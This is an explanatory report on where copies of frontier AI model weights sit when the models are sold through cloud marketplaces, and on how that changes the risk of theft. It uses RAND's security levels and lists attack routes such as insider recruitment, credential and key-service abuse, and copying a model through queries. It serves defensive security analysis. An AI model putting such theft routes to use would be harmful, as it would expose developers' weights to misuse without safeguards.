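# AI model weights on cloud marketplaces as a limit on the security of training clusters

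## Where do the weights of a frontier model sit once it is on sale?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT has billions of them, and they are most of what the developer gets for its spending on chips, data and research. Anyone who gets a copy and has enough chips to run it can use the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice a theft.

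Plans to prevent such theft often centre on the training cluster, the large group of linked AI chips on which a developer trains its models. A cluster is a natural thing to guard because it has a known location and a limited staff. But developers make money by selling access to finished models, and many business customers prefer to buy through the cloud company they already use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud companies (or "hyperscalers"), each run a model marketplace, which sells access to models from several developers. Amazon's is called Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and Google's Vertex AI. Selling a model this way usually means putting copies of its weights in data centres far from the training cluster, often under another company's staff. The benefit of securing the training cluster therefore depends in part on where those copies are and who runs the machines that hold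 them.

### Why serving needs a full copy of the weights

Training sets the model's weights. Over weeks or months, chips run huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights until the model behaves as the developer wants. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. The customer never receives the weights, but the host, the company that operates the machines running the model, needs them.

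A language model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips perform many multiplications with the weights, layer by layer. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only some of the weights. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use different weights, so the serving machines keep all of them loaded.

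Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish their models' sizes, but a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. The Nvidia GB300 chip has about 288 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least four chips. Operators normally use more, both for speed and to leave room for the working data of each conversation. A rack of 72 such chips has about 20 terabytes of memory, so a busy data centre can hold many working copies of the model, in addition to the stored copy from which its machines load the weights.

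In practice, a complete copy of a commercial model sits close to wherever it runs, because keeping part of the model on the developer's own servers and the rest in a distant cloud data centre would make it very slow. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, produces about 98 tokens a second, or one roughly every 10 milliseconds, according to a measurement by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* reproduces. Northern Virginia and Stockholm are about 6,600 kilometres apart, and light in optical fibre covers around 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 66 milliseconds to go there and back. A model split between the two places would have to make that trip for every token. Some serving software produces several tokens per pass, which would shorten the delay per token but not remove it.

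### Dedicated training clusters

Project Rainier is an example of a cluster built around one developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, built it for Anthropic and announced in October 2025 that it was running, with nearly half a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in several data centres across the United States. The best-known site is near New Carlisle, Indiana.

"Dedicated" here means that one developer uses the chips, though that developer may not own them or employ the people who maintain them. Project Rainier is in Amazon's data centres, so Anthropic relies on Amazon's physical security even before it offers a model for sale.

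Such a cluster may also serve models as well as train them. When AWS announced that Rainier was running, it said it expected Anthropic to be using more than one million Trainium2 chips for training and serving by the end of 2025. A developer that has paid for the chips will want to use them for whatever is most urgent. The cluster's security then has to cope with a stream of requests from outside, unless the developer keeps the training and serving parts separate.

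### RAND's five security levels

The most common scale for comparing how well sites protect weights comes from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably stop. It also gives a rough size for each kind of attack.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough size of the operation |
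|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

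The steps between security levels are uneven. Going from SL4 to SL5 means preparing for an attacker with a hundred times the budget, who may also have spent decades building access to hardware suppliers and communications networks. SL3 adds the threat from insiders, people with legitimate access to an organisation's systems. People disagree about whether insiders include the staff of a cloud company that hosts the model.

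A security level describes the defences around one system, so the same weights can sit behind SL4 defences in one building and SL2 defences in another.

### Amazon Bedrock: the cloud company runs the model

There are three arrangements for serving a model, and they differ in who runs the machines. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs them: a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI delivers its model to AWS, which serves it to customers on AWS's own chips and serving software.

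According to AWS's *Generative AI data protection with Amazon Bedrock*, developers deliver their model to a storage bucket (a container for files in AWS's storage service) that they can only write to. AWS then runs the model from a "model deployment account", a walled-off set of machines, storage and permissions. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that each developer has a dedicated deployment account and that developers cannot access these accounts.

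According to Bedrock's data-protection documentation as of 2025, the Bedrock team at AWS owns and operates the deployment accounts. Each developer has one in every region where Bedrock is available (a region is a geographic group of data centres that a cloud company sells as one location). After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in those accounts. The description of this step doesn't expressly mention weights, but an account that serves the model must also have access to them. Poolside, a developer of coding models that also uses Bedrock, tells its customers that its models are stored encrypted in a Bedrock deployment account.

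Even if a region has an account for a developer's models, not all of them are necessarily there, because AWS can load only some of them or leave the account empty.

AWS wrote all this to reassure customers about privacy. A bank that uses Claude on Bedrock does not want Anthropic to read its prompts, and denying Anthropic access to the deployment account is a sensible way to prevent that. But the account also holds a copy of Anthropic's weights, so Anthropic depends on AWS to guard them and report any break-in. AWS also has technical barriers against its own staff, but it designs and maintains them itself.

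### Claude Platform on AWS: the developer runs the model

Since 2026, Anthropic has also sold Claude to AWS customers through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS. According to the AWS user guide, Anthropic operates this service, whereas AWS operates the inference stack for Bedrock. AWS provides login, access controls and billing for the new service, but the models run on what AWS calls "Anthropic-managed infrastructure".

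The machines that run Claude Platform on AWS need not belong to Amazon. In the same guide, AWS warns customers that inference "may route to Anthropic's primary cloud" and that their data may not reside in AWS. *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* likewise says that Anthropic processes customers' data outside the AWS boundary. On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS processes the data. Anthropic's technical documentation says that the service's pool of computing capacity is separate from those of Bedrock and Anthropic's own direct service.

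For customers, "on AWS" mostly describes how they log in and pay. Anthropic keeps control of the software that loads and runs the weights, so it can choose which of its staff have access, keep its own logs and shut a system down without asking anyone. This gives it more control than it has on Bedrock, but not full control, because it rents much of its computing power. When a developer runs its model on rented machines, a cloud company still owns the building, maintains the hardware and runs the control plane (the software and credentials it uses to manage all its machines).

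### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud: the model runs on the customer's premises

Some customers cannot send their data to an outside data centre, for example because they handle classified information. For them, Google sells Google Distributed Cloud, hardware and software that run in the customer's own building. Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer its Gemini models this way. In August 2025 it made them generally available on the "air-gapped" version, which has no connection to the internet or to the rest of Google's cloud.

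In an air-gapped deployment, the model has to be brought to the customer's data, so a copy of the weights is kept on the customer's premises. Google, the customer or a partner company may run the equipment day to day, but the customer controls physical access and could in principle remove a machine from its rack. The air gap makes it much harder for an outside hacker to reach the weights, but it also prevents Google from monitoring the system over the network as it would its own data centres. Google therefore relies on encryption and hardware protections to keep the customer from accessing the weights.

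Google's arrangement is unusual because it both develops the model and runs the cloud. When Google sells Gemini through Vertex AI, no other company needs a copy of the weights, and the number of regions on offer shows only how widely Google has spread its own model. The weights do leave Google's buildings when it sells Gemini on Distributed Cloud.

### Why a marketplace listing does not show who holds the weights

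A model's listing on a cloud marketplace does not prove that the cloud provider holds its weights. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that Microsoft Foundry would offer Claude, and advertised its cloud, Azure, as the only one with both Claude and GPT. Customers could easily have concluded that Microsoft held a copy of Claude, but *Claude AI Now Available in Microsoft Foundry and Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a launch report by the programming site C# Corner, noted that Anthropic managed the underlying infrastructure.

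Anthropic's later announcements support this. Claude became generally available in Foundry at the end of June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* lists two versions that customers can choose between, one "hosted on Azure" and one "hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic says the latter is the service it previously called the Foundry Preview. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes the option to run on Azure infrastructure as new with general availability. So for about seven months Microsoft sold access to Claude while the model ran on infrastructure that Anthropic managed.

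The version on Azure did put weights in Microsoft's data centres. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that it runs there on racks of Nvidia GB300 chips, starting with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still operates the inference, so this is a clearer case of a developer running its own model on a hyperscaler's machines than Claude Platform on AWS.

InfoQ (2026), a news site for software engineers, reported in July that Anthropic also remained the "independent data processor" for prompts and outputs in the Azure version. Customers could choose "Global" processing or a "data zone", which keeps requests within one part of the world, but the only data zone for Claude was in the United States. InfoQ quoted a Reddit commenter who works with Dutch financial firms and said that a client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow the use of Claude through Foundry for this reason. Such privacy complaints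 also matter for where the weights sit, because Anthropic and Microsoft would have to put a copy of Claude in Europe to satisfy the bank.

Microsoft, by contrast, runs OpenAI's models in Foundry itself. Two models can therefore appear in the same catalogue, at the same kind of address and on the same bill, while different companies control their weights. Microsoft added Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to Foundry on 9 November, the day of their release (Microsoft, 2026). Their listing alone does not establish whether a copy of the weights went to Azure, because Anthropic recommends the version on its own infrastructure to customers who want a model that Azure does not yet have.

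### Regions that accept requests and regions that hold weights

The number of regions in which a cloud company advertises a model as "available" can be much higher than the number of places that hold the weights. Amazon Bedrock's cross-region inference, for example, lets a customer send a request to one region and have another region answer it. *Securing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference*, HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy of an AWS article, defines the source region as the one where the customer makes the request and the destination region as the one where AWS runs the model. Only the destination region needs the weights.

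AWS offers three kinds of routing, which it compares in AWS's *Regionale Verfügbarkeit nach Modellen*, the German edition of its guide to where models are available:

- In-region: the request never leaves the region that the customer chose.
- Geographic: AWS may send the request to any of several regions in the same part of the world, such as the United States or the European Union.
- Global: AWS may send the request to any of its commercial regions.

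In-region service is the best evidence that a region holds a copy of the weights, since the model has to run in the region where the request arrives. Geographic routing shows that at least one region in the area has a copy, and AWS sometimes lists the regions that might. Global routing gives almost no information about whether any particular place has one.

Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026, shows how far the two counts can differ. AWS's model card for customers, *Claude Fable 5.1*, listed 35 regions that accept requests as of November. Of these, 33 are commercial regions, including Cape Town and Calgary, and two are GovCloud regions, which AWS reserves for US government work. But 27 of the commercial regions offer only global routing, so when a customer in Bahrain uses the local address, the model may run on another continent.

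AWS names the destinations for requests from the other six commercial regions, all in the United States and Canada. These requests can run in Northern Virginia, Ohio or Oregon, and those from Northern California, central Canada or Calgary can also run in the region where they start. AWS also offers in-region service in GovCloud West. By AWS's account, then, Fable 5.1 can run in seven regions, each of which presumably holds a copy of the weights or can load one at short notice. The true number is probably higher, because AWS may also use some of the other 28 regions as destinations.

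OpenAI's models, which reached Bedrock after Microsoft's exclusive rights over them ended, follow a similar pattern. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates the model's release there to 8 September 2026. Two days later, the model card, AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 17 regions that accept requests, but only Oregon offered in-region service.

| Model | Marketplace | As of | Regions that accept requests | Places where the model can run, by AWS's or Anthropic's account |
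|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Amazon Bedrock | November 2026 | 35 | Seven named regions, all in the United States and Canada |
| GPT-6 Astra | Amazon Bedrock | September 2026 | 17 | Oregon, and other US regions without names |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Amazon Bedrock | August 2026 | More than 25 | Regions in India, among others |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 | Microsoft Foundry, Azure version | June 2026 | No region count | A US data zone, or "Global" |

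These counts can change quickly, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family (Sol, Terra and Luna). Sol started on Bedrock in July 2026 in two regions, Northern Virginia and Ohio, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available*. By August, AWS was offering all three versions in more than 25 regions through cross-region inference, according to AWS and Dickens's *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*. Most of that growth could have happened without new copies of the weights, because AWS can open a region to customers by changing only its routing rules.

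India was an exception. AWS introduced routing for Terra and Luna that keeps every request inside the country, across regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad. *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (AWS, 2026) presents this as a way to meet data residency requirements, which are rules about the country in which a company may process its data. If requests cannot leave India, the model has to be in India too. Rules meant to protect customers' data therefore also push the weights of frontier models into more countries.

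Pricing also gives AWS a reason to copy the model to more regions. AWS charges $11 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra when the customer wants the request to stay in Oregon or within the US, and $10 when AWS may send it anywhere in the world. A customer without legal constraints will tend to take the discount. AWS can then use idle chips in any region that already has a copy of the model, so copies in more regions give it more chips to choose from.

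Availability can also shrink from one version to the next. AWS launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. For Fable 5.1, AWS offered only global routing in Stockholm, so a copy of the older model in Sweden is weak evidence that the newer one is there too.

Outsiders can only make inferences like these, because AWS publishes its routing information for customers concerned about their own data. The article on securing cross-region inference, for instance, says that none of a customer's data stays in a destination region. Customers can therefore find out fairly precisely where AWS stores their records, but only roughly which data centres hold the model that processes them. Even an exact list of regions would not show how many copies of the weights exist, because a region contains several data centres, and each group of serving chips within them has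 its own copy in memory.

Customers who adapt a model to their own needs create further versions of it. AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026) explains that a customised model is by default available only in the region and account where the customer created it. The customer must copy it to use it elsewhere, so these models, at least, move to another region only when someone deliberately copies them.

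### Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model on three clouds

Amazon Bedrock offers Claude Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic released it on 7 April 2026 only to selected organisations, as part of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. The model can find sophisticated vulnerabilities in software and show how an attacker would exploit them, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

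As that title indicates, Bedrock offered the model from the first day. So did Google, where Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president at Google Cloud, announced on 7 April that a select group of customers could use it on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the new name for Vertex AI. Microsoft listed it in its catalogue the same month, with priority for customers who work on cyber defence (*Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, 2026). All three hyperscalers therefore offered a model that Anthropic considered too risky for general sale.

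Three outside companies were selling access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but probably only two of them, AWS and Google, held its weights. AWS runs the models on Bedrock itself, so a copy almost certainly went into its deployment accounts. Google sells Claude as a managed service through its own cloud, which makes a copy on Google's machines likely. Microsoft probably had none, because Claude did not run on Azure until the end of June.

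The restriction on Mythos limited who could send it requests. A model with few approved users can still run in many data centres, and for later versions the list of users no longer limits where the weights are held. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic sells it to everyone. Mythos is only for organisations that Anthropic has approved.

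On Bedrock, the safeguards for Fable 5.1 include classifiers, programs that check for dangerous content and block the request when they find it. Customers cannot switch the classifiers off, but a thief who ran the stolen weights on other machines could leave them out. If "the same underlying model" means the same weights, as it appears to, every data centre that serves Fable to the public also holds the weights a thief would need to run Mythos.

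## How do more copies, sites and staff change the risk of theft?

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so a developer that keeps copies in its training cluster and in 20 cloud data centres can lose the model through a breach at any of the 21 sites. More copies therefore mean more risk, but how much more depends on the kind of attack. Burglars who break into one data centre can take only what is in that building, while a hacker who steals the right credential from a cloud company may be able to reach its data centres in every region, however many there are.

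### Which attacks grow with the number of sites?

The RAND (2024) study that defines the five security levels also lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. The list draws on interviews with 32 experts. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the methods against real systems. RAND does not say how each risk changes as a developer adds serving sites, but we can mostly infer this from how the attacks work.

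| Category of attack | Example | What the risk mainly grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised physical access | Posing as a cleaner to reach a server | Sites |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Tapping a cable | Sites and the links between them |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Finding a badly guarded extra copy | Copies |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or threatening an employee | Staff with access |
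| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking an engineer into revealing a password | Staff with access |
| Supply chain attacks | Tampering with a supplier's software | Hosts and their suppliers |
| Undermining the access control system | Stealing a key that approves logins | Hosts |
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a software flaw | Different software systems |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting serving software, or copying a model through queries | Different serving systems, and customers |

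The risk of physical attack grows most directly with the number of sites, because each site has its own doors, guards, cleaners and repair contractors. One of RAND's examples is a data centre in Chicago where thieves overpowered the guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. A developer that serves its model from more countries also has to worry about more governments. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

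An intruder who gets into the building may still be unable to steal the weights if the host encrypts them or uses hardware barriers against people with physical access. But RAND warns that encryption alone is not enough, since an intruder can leave a device that records a password or key the next time an authorised person logs in.

Extra copies add risk when they are less well guarded than the main one. RAND gives the example of Uber, where attackers found backups of user data in a less secure part of the company's systems. A model that has been on sale for a while could leave similar copies behind. When a host stops serving an old version in some region, someone has to delete the copy there, and on Bedrock the developer cannot check that AWS has done so.

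The two best-known leaks of model weights both started with copies the developer had given to outsiders. Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In January 2024, Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required anyone to break into a training cluster, but the cases are only partly comparable to a cloud marketplace, because the recipients had the files, which marketplace customers do not.

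The risk from bribery and threats depends on how many people have access to the weights. This number grows more slowly than the number of sites, because the same engineers can manage many regions remotely. But each new host adds its own engineers, whom the developer does not hire or vet. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that weights cannot be secure unless very few people, perhaps a few dozen, have authorised access. Others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unrealistic.

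Recruiting an insider is also easier than many people assume. As RAND points out, a foreign spy does not have to admit to being one. The spy can pose as a journalist, an activist or a business partner, whichever best fits the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive, for example, might agree to help a supposed campaigner for transparency.

The risk of credential theft also depends mainly on the number of staff, but each theft can do much wider damage because an engineer's login may work in many regions. RAND's experts were particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets certain people get past the normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons.

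The risk from software flaws grows less with the number of sites. If 20 sites run the same serving software, a hacker who finds an unknown flaw in it may be able to use it at all of them, so the twentieth site adds little risk. It adds more if its operators are slow to install updates. Adding a host or type of chip also brings in new software, which can have flaws of its own. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and each type needs its own drivers and tools.

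Supply chain risk likewise grows with the number of hosts, because each of them brings its own suppliers. From the developer's point of view, the host is itself a supplier with access to the weights. RAND's examples of supply chain attacks include ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure that allowed attackers to take over customers' accounts remotely. (A host's executives could also order or permit a theft, which is a problem for contracts and law more than for security teams.)

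### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights from the training cluster and a 1% chance at each of 20 serving sites. If the developer then spends heavily on the cluster and cuts its risk from 5% to 0.5%, how far the total risk falls depends on whether a failure affects one site or all of them.

If the sites fail independently, a theft at one makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. The simplest method is to calculate the chance that nothing goes wrong and subtract it from one. The cluster gets through the year safely with a probability of 0.95, and each serving site with a probability of 0.99. For all of them to do so, the probabilities multiply:

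- Before the improvement: 1 − (0.95 × 0.99²⁰) = 1 − (0.95 × 0.818) = 22.3%
- After the improvement: 1 − (0.995 × 0.99²⁰) = 1 − (0.995 × 0.818) = 18.6%

Making the cluster ten times safer removes only about a sixth of the total risk. Even a perfectly secure cluster would leave an 18.2% risk, the chance that at least one of the 20 serving sites fails.

Now suppose that all 20 sites depend on a single control plane, and that a thief can get the weights from them only by breaking into it. The chance of this is still 1% a year, but the sites now fall together or not at all. The 0.99 therefore counts once instead of 20 times:

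- Before the improvement: 1 − (0.95 × 0.99) = 5.95%, or about 6%
- After the improvement: 1 − (0.995 × 0.99) = 1.495%, or about 1.5%

The same work on the cluster now removes three-quarters of the risk.

The two improvements are similar in percentage points (3.7 and 4.5), but they leave different risks. Over four years, the developer is still more likely than not to lose the model with independent sites, compared with a chance of about 6% with the shared control plane.

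A shared control plane is not necessarily safer in practice. A system that gives access to 20 sites is a much more attractive target than any one of them, so the chance of a break-in may be well above 1%. The next table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| How the 20 serving sites fail | Total yearly risk, cluster at 5% | Total yearly risk, cluster at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 1% each | 22.3% | 18.6% |
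| Independently, 0.1% each | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| All together, 1% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| All together, 10% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| In two groups, 1% for each group | 6.9% | 2.5% |

The benefit of securing the training cluster depends on how weak security is at the sites that serve the model and how correlated those sites' security failures are. If the serving sites are poorly secured, most of the risk remains whatever the developer does to the cluster. Securing the cluster is very valuable when the serving sites are well secured, because the cluster may then be the easiest place to steal the weights from.

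Real deployments probably look most like the last row of the table, with some extra risk at each building. A model on Amazon's and Google's clouds depends on two control planes, each covering many regions. The training cluster may also be on one of these clouds. Project Rainier is in Amazon's data centres, so a serious failure across AWS could expose both the cluster and the copies on Bedrock, even with guards and locked cages around the cluster.

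### Security failures at Microsoft and Google

There seems to be no public case of someone stealing a frontier model's weights from a hyperscaler. The closest evidence is other security failures at these companies, which at least show how far the effects of one mistake can spread.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the emails of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They had obtained one of the signing keys that Microsoft's systems use to approve logins, and used it to forge approvals. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

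Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government accounts too. With both the key and the flaw, the hackers could enter essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, anywhere in the world. This was a shared failure in terms of the worked example, because the number of data centres holding the mailboxes made no difference.

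The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft used to replace its consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to this process. It had no system to warn staff about old keys. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had also failed to notice the intrusion. The State Department discovered it, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence.

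If a host runs a developer's model, the developer would likewise need the host's records to explain a theft.

The hackers took emails, and there is no sign that they reached any weights. Access to a mailbox does not give access to the separate systems that store models. Weights are also much larger than emails, so a cap on how much data can leave a facility might prevent hackers from stealing them.

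A flaw disclosed in September 2025 in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that organisations use to manage their users' accounts and permissions, could have reached even further. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found that Microsoft's services used a special kind of login token to act on behalf of users, and that an old interface failed to check which organisation a token came from. An attacker could create a token in a test account and use it to pose as an administrator at almost any organisation that used Entra ID.

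Such an administrator can gain control of the organisation's resources on Azure. An attacker using the flaw could therefore have reached any weights a developer stored there, depending on the developer's other protections. Mollema reported the flaw in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it within days. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had abused it.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers were not allowed to work on these systems directly, so US staff with security clearances, called "digital escorts", entered commands for them. ProPublica found that many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using China-based engineers for this work.

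ProPublica's reporting showed that a data centre's location can be a poor guide to who maintains it. If an engineer in one country can affect servers in another, a list of serving regions leaves out some of the places where a foreign government could put pressure on staff. The reporting concerned military data, not weights, and ProPublica did not report that anyone had stolen data in this way.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information by uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During this time, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese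 technology company and began to set up another. The trade secrets that the department describes do not include weights.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was not enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google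 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The judge found Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped his defence, but it is not reassuring about Google's security, because he copied documents over about eleven months and could still download them to a personal computer in December 2023. A more careful spy might have done better, although terabytes of weights are much harder to move unnoticed than documents. The case is weaker evidence on whether hosting adds to the risk, because Google was protecting its own secrets and a developer without a cloud business could also have hired Ding.

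### Are hyperscalers safer than developers?

The worked example assumes that each serving site is safer than the training cluster. If hyperscalers are better at security than developers, moving weights to them could make theft less likely. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have spent many years protecting data for banks and governments, and their security teams are much larger than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. RAND notes that organisations gain various protections simply by using modern cloud providers. It recommends that those with only basic security use established products over home-made ones, because home-made ones are more likely to create new weaknesses than to fix old ones.

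Developers' own security has had plenty of room for improvement. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group that works on ways for AI developers to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. In a May 2025 talk, she estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some might have begun work on SL4 and others were well behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Her estimate was informal and is now a year and a half old, but a copy in a hyperscaler's data centre is surely safer than one on a laptop.

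A developer can reduce its risk by using more sites if they are better defended. Suppose it serves a model from five sites of its own, each with a 5% yearly risk of theft. If the risks are independent, the chance that someone steals the weights from at least one site in a year is 22.6%. With 20 hyperscaler sites at 1% each, it is 18.2%.

However, this works only if the developer moves the weights and deletes its own copies. If it keeps its five sites and adds the hyperscaler's 20, the risk of theft rises to 36.7%. Developers tend to keep their own sites when they add a hyperscaler's, as Anthropic has with Claude.

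Microsoft's security record is an obvious objection to the idea that hyperscalers are safer. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked in 2023, so the industry as a whole may have been more secure. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, also described significant work at Microsoft to improve its basic security and "eliminate tech debt" (Joyce, 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). More than a year later, however, Mollema found the Entra ID flaw in an old interface that Microsoft had not yet retired.

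Hyperscalers also attract more attackers. A spy agency might want to break into AWS or Azure for many reasons unrelated to AI, since so many companies and governments keep their data there. Once inside, it may need little extra effort to look for weights. More generally, RAND argues that state attackers develop tools and access once and then use them in many operations, so estimates based on the full cost of a single attack understate the danger they pose.

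Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, argues that AI companies invest too little in security because they would bear only part of the harm from an attack and because outspending competitors on security puts them at a disadvantage (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A host may have even less reason to pay for the strongest protection, because if thieves took the weights, it would lose customers and reputation, while the developer would lose its main product.

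Hyperscalers are probably safer than most developers against ordinary criminals, who tend to succeed where basic security is poor. Their advantage against the most capable states is much less clear. These attackers can spend years looking for a weakness in a shared system, which would give them far more than a single developer's model.

### Copying a model through queries

An attacker can also copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights. In "distillation", the attacker sends the model a huge number of queries and trains another model on the answers. RAND also lists "model extraction", in which the attacker uses the answers to work out the model's weights. Researchers have recovered a small part of several OpenAI models this way through ordinary customer access, but RAND's experts disagreed widely about whether the method could work for a whole model. These risks grow with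 the number of customers and sales channels, and securing the training cluster does not reduce them. The best defence is to spot suspicious patterns of queries, which depends on who can see the queries. Anthropic can look for such patterns itself on Claude Platform on AWS, but on Bedrock, where AWS runs the models, developers depend largely on AWS to detect abuse and tell them about it. An attacker could also split the queries between Bedrock, Google's marketplace and Anthropic's own service. Each company might then see what looks like an ordinary heavy user, and they would have to compare records to discover the copying.

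## Can the cloud company's own staff reach the weights?

An individual technician or administrator at AWS probably cannot reach the weights of a model on Bedrock with normal tools, because AWS has removed most of the ways for its staff to log in to the machines. Amazon as a company probably could reach them, since it designs those machines, writes the software that protects them and decides which software they run. Google and Microsoft have published less about how they protect other developers' models.

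### From storage to chip memory

A cloud company can store weights as an encrypted file, but the chips need the decrypted numbers to run the model. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that serving requires, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The paper presents a design for protecting weights on machines that the developer does not trust, not a description of how Anthropic serves Claude.

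Every data centre that serves a model therefore has readable weights somewhere inside it. The table follows them from storage to the AI chips.

| Stage | Are the weights readable there? | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|
| File in cloud storage | Only with the key | Whoever runs the key service or can change its rules |
| Main memory of the server | Yes, but special hardware can limit this to one approved program | The host, or the processor's hardware |
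| Connection from the server's processor to its AI chips | On some hardware; other hardware encrypts the connection | The host, or the chips at each end |
| Memory of the AI chips | Yes, because the chips calculate with them | The chips' hardware and control software |

While the weights are in storage, the weak point is usually the encryption key. Large files are often encrypted with one key, which is itself encrypted with a second key that stays inside a key management service. The service decrypts the first key only for the users and programs that its rules allow, so anyone who can change the rules can get the weights without seeing the second key.

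Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps its encrypted weights and its keys on AWS. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the file, edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. AWS could do much the same, because it runs the key service and has physical and network access to it.

The developer can instead run the key service on its own machines. The host then cannot change the rules, but the developer has to build a secure service itself and connect it to an outside network. The safest option is to create the key inside a protected part of the serving machine and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. This option is awkward in practice because these protected areas often have no permanent storage for a key.

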